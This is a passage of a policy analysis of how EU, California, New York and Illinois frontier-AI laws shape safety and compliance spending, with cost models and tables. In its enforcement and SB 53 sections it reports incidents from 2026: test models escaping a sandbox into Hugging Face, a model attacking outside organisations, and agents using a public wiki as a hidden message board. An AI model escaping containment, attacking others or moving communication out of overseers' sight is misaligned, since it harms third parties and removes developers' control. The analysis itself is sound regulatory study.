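| Mitigation | Safeguards | "appropriate", "sufficiently robust" | Grows, mostly when a model enters a new tier |
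| Cybersecurity | Security | "adequate level" of protection | Grows, but can fall to zero |

The Code's ten commitments do not include research, the remaining kind of safety effort. The introductory recitals say the Code should encourage providers to advance the state of the art, but a provider could fulfil all ten commitments without a research programme of its own.

The Code's closest equivalent to a spending rule is a measure requiring management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk, in amounts "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The budget should therefore grow with the risks, but the measure sets no amount or percentage, and a provider that considers its risks small can set a small budget.

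Much therefore depends on three terms defined in the Code's glossary. "Best practice" is whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, which can mean following either best practice or the state of the art. Under a recital, however, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

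These definitions tie each provider's duties to progress across the field. When one laboratory develops a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, other providers may have to match it, even if their own models haven't changed. In the formula for additional spending, the required effort (R) therefore depends partly on what the leading developers do voluntarily (V). The law should add little to the spending of a developer that already leads on safety and more to that of one that lags behind. It also gives companies a perverse incentive not to invent expensive safeguards, because a company that invents one may make it compulsory for itself. Advances in the state of the art could also reduce required spending, for example if researchers automate a test that used to need a team of experts.

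The tiers set a schedule for safeguards based on capability rather than compute. For the four compulsory risks, a signatory has to define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It chooses how far apart to place them and which safeguards each one needs. Spending is therefore likely to rise in steps. As an invented example, if a provider reached a new tier with every tenfold increase in training compute, and each tier quadrupled the cost of its safeguards, the average elasticity would be about 0.6 (the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 10). That is below the roughly 0.78 that a safety budget needs to keep its share of training costs. Between tiers, the elasticity could be close to zero. A provider with widely spaced tiers could comply with the Code while its safety budget fell as a share of training costs.

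Better algorithms could have the opposite effect. If a model reaches a new tier with no more training compute than the previous model, the required safeguards increase even though scale, as measured by the threshold, hasn't increased.

Some of the Code's exemptions also depend on capability. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already been through the process, and if nothing else suggests that it is materially more dangerous. The provider can then skip the outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates. So if the company in the example later releases a smaller, cheaper version of its model, compliance should cost much less for that version, even if it also exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This makes it less likely that compliance spending will rise simply because more models exceed the threshold.

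The security commitment has its own exemption, for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. There would be little point in stealing such a model, but the exemption means that a competitor's release can end a provider's security duties. Small and medium-sized companies can also put less detail in their reports, however large their model is.

Overall, paperwork stays roughly flat while evaluations, safeguards and security can grow. The provider largely decides how fast they grow, because it writes the tiers, picks the safety margin and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, so the Code's effect on spending depends on how often the Office disagrees.

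### The AI Office's powers

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a provider to fix a problem. Christoph explains that the Office can ask for access to a model's source code. In the most serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

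The Office can start a structured dialogue with a provider before it demands access or orders a remedy. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. In principle, the Commission could use this process to get a specific safeguard from one company, such as another round of outside testing, without proving a violation. This is probably the Act's most direct way to increase safety effort at a single developer.

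According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these questions covered how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Not every provider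 received them, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

These questions cover the Code's costlier duties, which is some evidence that the Office treats compliance as more than paperwork. They don't show that any company has spent more as a result.

Incidents that summer were a harder test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Commission spokesperson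 Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company reported it without undue delay.

On 11 September, Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models, but only "in extreme cases and where necessary". In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the requests as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

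By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most relevant to additional spending, but the answers aren't public. Even if they were, it would be difficult to tell which changes the companies made because of the law and which they made out of embarrassment.

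Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

One obstacle is that the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have disputed whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission's side has a textual argument, because *Article 55* in RGPD's version mentions risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Signatories of the Code also commit to managing risk throughout a model's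 life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

The outcome matters for safety spending because developers use their newest models, often their most capable, internally before selling them. If the research exemption covers this period, the Act lets developers decide how much to spend on containing these models before release. If it doesn't, the duties begin earlier and apply to more of the work not counted in training compute.

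### Staff and the AI Omnibus

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. If the evaluation unit and the AI Safety unit are the same, it had about a third of the staff those experts wanted. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

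The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A staff of 36 would then have between two and seven people per provider to read the frameworks and reports, check the tests and follow up on incidents. To keep the number of providers that low, the drafters urged the Commission to raise the threshold, find other criteria, or make it quicker for providers to contest their classification. Any of these would let the staff concentrate on the most dangerous models.

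A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Cornelißen notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

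The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026, probably made the shortage worse. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. It seems to have left the duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* marks no amendments, and WSGR Data Advisor confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the enforcement powers. But the Commission originally proposed giving the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. The Office now enforces rules for both groups, in addition to its work on the models.

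The shortage of staff matters more under this law than it would under one with fixed requirements. A regulator can quickly check whether a provider has published a training summary, but to judge whether a safety margin is "appropriate", it needs people who could have run the tests themselves. In November, Uuk summarised an open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, who argued that the most demanding duties rely on the providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including what providers report about compute use and test results. Until it does, the Office is unlikely to notice if a provider sets its tiers too generously.

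## What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, but it doesn't set a safety standard for models or a minimum level of safety spending. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and Illinois's law also requires a yearly outside audit.

All three laws define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same way. California's version, as AGORA reproduces it, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the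 control of its developer or user. Many separate small frauds wouldn't count, because the damage must come from one incident. The EU's Code is broader, since it also covers harmful manipulation and risks to public health and fundamental rights.

### Duties of every frontier developer

SB 53's lighter duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The report would fit on a page, and a developer can include it in the system card, the document companies usually publish with a new model.

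The developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

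The whistleblower rules bar a developer from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The rules protect only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Anyone else at the company has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

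The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for missing a report.

### Additional duties of large frontier developers

A large frontier developer must also write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Five concern the models: how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, which mitigations it applies, how it reviews the tests and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The other five concern the organisation, including its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice.

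The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. These reports are due only when a developer releases a model to outsiders. For models in internal use, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments.

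Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously through an internal channel. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. They may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

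### A duty to keep one's own promises

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute is a little stronger than that suggests, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but the developer decides what to put in the framework.

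SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less than they intend to do, because it holds each large developer to its own framework. For example, one developer might commit to three months of testing by outside experts before each release and to holding back any model that fails, while another commits only to considering, case by case, whether testing is appropriate. Both comply if they follow their frameworks, though the first may spend a hundred times as much. If the first then cuts its testing to two months, it violates SB 53, while the second can skip testing altogether once it has considered whether to test.

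There is some sign that developers respond to SB 53 by limiting their binding commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the law. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, but the description needn't include a firm commitment.

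SB 53 lets the developer choose most of the required effort (R) in the formula for additional spending. A cautious developer will set R at or below what it would do anyway (V), so at first the law adds little except paperwork. It could add more later if the developer wants to cut its testing because of competition, since the old framework still binds it until it adopts a weaker one. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to do that. It has to publish a justification, which might embarrass it, but the act sets no standard for that justification.

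The ten subjects also do not make R rise with compute. A developer can comply with SB 53 whether it devotes 10 percent or 0.1 percent of its research compute to safety.

Defenders of this design think that detailed rules would go out of date too quickly. For this reason, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. His *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. They say companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and the government verifies what they claim.

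Verification is the weaker part of SB 53. The state receives incident reports, confidential summaries and tips from employees, and the attorney general can sue. But unlike the EU's AI Office, no agency has the power under the act to test a model or inspect a company.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum safety measures and hold companies to them, rather than let developers choose their own. Such a rule could raise spending at the developers that do least, which SB 53 can't do if those developers write modest frameworks.

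### What the vetoed bill would have required

SB 1047 went much further than SB 53. Before it started training a covered model, a developer would have needed safety procedures, including cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

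That prohibition would have required a developer to do whatever was needed to bring the risk down to a reasonable level, regardless of what it had promised. The necessary spending would probably have risen as models became more dangerous, even without a figure in the law. But nobody knew in advance what "unreasonable" would mean, so a developer couldn't have been sure how much spending was enough.

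SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire outside auditors. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, updated the bill's scope and set auditing standards. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Lawfare also lists developer liability for catastrophic harms among the bill's provisions. The bill tied its fines to the cost of a model's training compute.

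Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. SB 53 addressed the second objection by dropping the standards, but did little about the first because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may eventually need separate legislation.

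Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to the committee, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to only those incidents that cause harm.

### New York and Illinois

The original text of New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The original text also required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities and conduct yearly safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

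When Governor Hochul signed the act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments modelled on SB 53. Legislators in both California and New York passed a standard of reasonable safety, and in both states the governor replaced it, or had it replaced, with a duty to disclose.

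New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and makes developers register. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. Its most important addition may be a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If the office uses this power ambitiously, it might be able to specify what an adequate framework contains, which would give developers less say in how much effort is required. The California agencies that administer SB 53 have no comparable power.

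Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The framework it requires must cover the same ten subjects as California's. The law is distinctive in requiring a large frontier developer, from 2028, to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, requires the auditor to have experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish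 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit makes a framework harder to ignore. It may well lead some companies to spend more if they had planned to do less testing than they promised. But the auditor checks only compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and the law sets no standard for judging whether that framework is good enough. A developer with a vague framework should therefore pass easily. Companies might even cut specific promises from their frameworks before 2028 to give the auditor less to check.

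| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration or disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
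| Lead agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when an incident is discovered, while Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California's law. The firm's description of the three laws as a de facto national standard is better supported, because the big developers offer their models in every state. Dunne (2026) likewise describes them as an apparently coordinated set, with transparency from California, an oversight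 office from New York and audits from Illinois. In practice, a company has to meet the strictest version of each duty, so even one based in San Francisco will need to report within 72 hours and undergo an audit.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

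The definition of a critical safety incident shows why. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

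OpenAI's models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a break-in at a website is unlikely to injure anybody or cause $1 billion in damage, so it probably isn't one of the first three kinds of event. The strongest case is for the fourth, which requires no injury, but it would still take evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

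The obstacle was the degree of harm. The models' unreleased status doesn't seem to have been decisive, since SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use, and lawmakers therefore evidently expected some reports about unreleased models. A shorter deadline wouldn't have changed the outcome either, because the Illinois bill defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. The EU's Code, by contrast, has a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

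In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models can't bypass a company's internal controls.

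A monitoring duty would make SB 53 require a particular safety activity instead of a description of whatever the developer does. The cost would probably rise with the amount of training and testing, since there would be more activity to monitor. OpenAI's narrow proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but might miss models that misuse an outside website without touching confidential data, as OpenAI's agents may have done when they used the wiki in Graz as a message board.

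Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, has said Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. Its duties began before training, so they would have applied to models still being tested, though nobody knows whether the resulting safeguards would have worked.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit rests on the claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). SB 53 offers little support for such a claim. It allows the attorney general to seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. It doesn't penalize inadequate safeguards unless the developer promised better ones in its framework.

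But SB 53 leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state can bring claims under other laws. If California wins because the safeguards were inadequate, the court will have started to define the standard of care that SB 53 doesn't set. That could affect spending at every large developer, because a company could no longer protect itself just by keeping modest promises.

### Federal bills that would override state law

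Congress could replace all three state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI regulation without Congress. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, which aims to curb "onerous and excessive" state rules on AI, and the recommendations for legislation that the White House published in March 2026. IAPP notes that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. KPMG considers it unclear whether the federal government will challenge any of the three laws.

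In 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes requirements for frontier models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argued that in its current form it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

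Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin objected that it seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous uses of AI, and would make it very hard for the federal government to block them. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

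None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write that the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but they don't expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

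States could also voluntarily accept federal rules in place of their own. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Illinois bill extends this to the whole act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits about as strict as its own. Federal pre-emption would remove the state duties even if the federal ones were weaker.

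Pre-emption might change safety spending very little in the short run. Developers chose most of their own obligations under SB 53, and developers that sell in Europe would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements. The greater loss would be duties that haven't taken effect yet, such as the Illinois audits and any rules from New York's new office, and whatever the states might have added in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

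## How compliance costs and penalties change as models grow

How fast compliance spending rises with model size depends on what the developer is paying for. A frontier AI framework costs about the same to write whether the next model takes 10^26 FLOP or 10^28, but monitoring costs rise with the number of users. Larger expected fines could also raise spending by giving developers more reason to comply. Some fines in these laws and bills grow with the company or its training run, while others are fixed.

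### What a developer pays for

Some costs are fixed per company, however many models it trains. A developer needs lawyers, a framework, a way to report incidents and, in California and Illinois, an anonymous reporting channel for employees. It pays for these once, plus yearly updates.

Other costs recur with each model, mainly evaluations and the reports that go with them.

The remaining costs grow with the training run or with use, but at different rates. Evaluation compute rises even if the tests never change, because the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to its parameters. Developers commonly increase parameters and training data by about the same factor. A model with a hundred times the training compute then has ten times the parameters, and the same tests take ten times the compute, so the elasticity of evaluation compute with respect to training compute is 0.5. To keep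 the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute constant, the developer would also have to make the tests ten times longer, and it might well do so, since more capable models can work on longer tasks.

The cost of filters and monitoring rises with how much a model is used. If a filter adds 1 percent to the cost of running a model, the developer pays an extra $1 million when running costs are $100 million, and an extra $100 million when they are $10 billion. A very large model with few customers could therefore cost less to monitor than a small, popular one.

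Security costs probably rise in steps. Keeping out a criminal group with €1 million to spend takes about the same work whether the model is large or small. The cost jumps when a model becomes valuable enough to attract better-funded attackers, such as governments.

### Published estimates for the EU

The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It covers the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation, rather than the law the EU eventually passed.

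For internal evaluations, the estimate includes the cost of five full-time staff on San Francisco salaries, who work for three months at 10^24 FLOP and a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluators cost $3,000 per expert per day, plus €30,000 in fees and the time of the developer's own staff. Larger models are also assumed to be more likely to fail and need a second evaluation, with a failure rate of 10 percent at 10^24 FLOP and 90 percent at 10^26. Documentation and quality management cost the same for every model.

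| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by 72 percent while compute grows a hundredfold, an elasticity of about 0.12. But compliance's share of investment falls almost directly because of The Future Society's assumptions that hardware costs grow in proportion to compute and evaluation costs grow far more slowly. Extending the same method to 10^27 FLOP gives a compliance cost of about €1.6 million, less than 0.01 percent of an investment of nearly €20 billion. That seems too little to test such a model properly.

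The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. Here it means buying all the chips and networking equipment and paying staff for a year, about €2 billion for a 10^26 model. The same €1.41 million is between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of Denain and Wu's figure of $120 million to $560 million for the final training run alone.

The estimate also leaves out most of the costs that grow with scale, including evaluation compute, safeguards and security. The Future Society wanted to count only the new costs Article 28b would create, and it treated ordinary red-teaming and filtering harmful speech as things companies already did. Its total is therefore closer to an estimate of additional spending than of all compliance spending. The group used the result to argue for stricter rules.

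There seems to be no comparable estimate for the final Article 55 or the Code of Practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code says only that this work "merits significant investment of time and resources". It also cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward, but for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage expected big companies to manage the systemic-risk provisions without much trouble, with one exception. That is consistent with a low cost relative to their size, but it isn't a cost estimate.

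### Published estimates for US bills

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 at length without estimating what developers would pay. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, but not costs to developers.

Most of the available US figures come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who got them by asking language models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) looked at a proposed federal rule under Executive Order 14110 that would have made developers of very large models report to the Department of Commerce every quarter. The department expected the rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but the figure would have been 1,000 hours with only five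 companies.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Business groups had told the department that its figure was too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart concludes that official projections may be too optimistic. The chatbots' estimates for this rule are weak support, since one was below the official figure and another only slightly above it. Rinehart concedes that all the estimates are "heroic".

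The same method produced an estimate for a draft of New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, reports a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even at $395 an hour, the highest rate in the earlier article, the first year would cost only $0.4 million to $1.1 million. The draft covered testing and outside audits as well as paperwork, and a chatbot has no good way to price those from the text of a bill. (A much larger figure, in Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, is $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years, but that bill regulated automated decisions, whatever the size of the model.)

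Rinehart gives compliance hours per company and doesn't vary them with model size. If those hours were the whole cost, compliance spending wouldn't rise with model size at all (an elasticity of zero). No published study seems to estimate what these laws cost developers in evaluation compute, safeguards, monitoring or security. Those costs would have to grow for the laws to make safety spending keep pace with scale.

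### A worked example

Suppose that complying with the law costs a developer $15 million plus 0.5 percent of the cost of its training run. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Training run | Fixed part | Scaling part | Total | Share of run | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $15 million | $2.5 million | $17.5 million | 3.5% | 0.14 |
| $4,500 million | $15 million | $22.5 million | $37.5 million | 0.83% | 0.60 |
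| $13,500 million | $15 million | $67.5 million | $82.5 million | 0.61% | 0.82 |

Spending rises at every step while its share of the run falls. The largest run costs 27 times as much as the smallest, but compliance costs only 4.7 times as much. With a fixed part a and a rate b, the cost of compliance for a run of cost T is

S = a + bT

and the elasticity is the scaling part divided by the total:

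ε = bT / (a + bT)

The elasticity approaches 1 as T grows, and the share falls towards b, here 0.5 percent, but neither reaches its limit. These elasticities are with respect to the cost of the run. If training costs keep growing more slowly than compute, as in Epoch AI's trends, the elasticities with respect to FLOP are about a fifth lower, at 0.11, 0.47 and 0.64.

Sourced figures can replace only some of the example's inputs. A $500 million run is about 10^26 FLOP at the expensive end of Denain and Wu's range. Adding the top of Rinehart's range for the RAISE draft to The Future Society's total for a 10^26 model gives about $2.6 million, or 0.5 percent of the run's cost. This sum is very rough, because the two estimates overlap and are for different bills, but it is far below the example's $17.5 million. However, both estimates leave out the most expensive work. At the highest salary The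 Future Society used, the example's $15 million would pay about 33 safety researchers for a year, which isn't unreasonable for a company that has to test for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The example's 0.5 percent rate, which is separate from the 0.5 percent calculated here, has no source.

The true amounts could therefore be several times higher or lower, but the share would still fall as models grow, because any fixed cost combined with a proportional one has this effect.

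But the share could rise if the scaling part grew faster than the cost of the training run. Suppose it still starts at $2.5 million for the $500 million run but grows with the run's cost to the power of 1.5. It would reach $67.5 million for the $4.5 billion run and $351 million for the largest. The total would be 3.5 percent of the cost of the smallest run, 1.8 percent of the middle one and 2.7 percent of the largest. The share stops falling and begins to rise at a training cost of about $2.6 billion, where the elasticity passes 1.

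This could happen under the EU's Code because it links safeguards to capability tiers. In the original example, the developer would need to spend $157.5 million on the middle run to keep the share at 3.5 percent, $120 million more than the formula gives. A new tier could plausibly add that much if it required, say, protection against government hackers. A large rise in use could also add that much in monitoring costs. SB 53 would have this effect only if the developer had written such requirements into its own framework.

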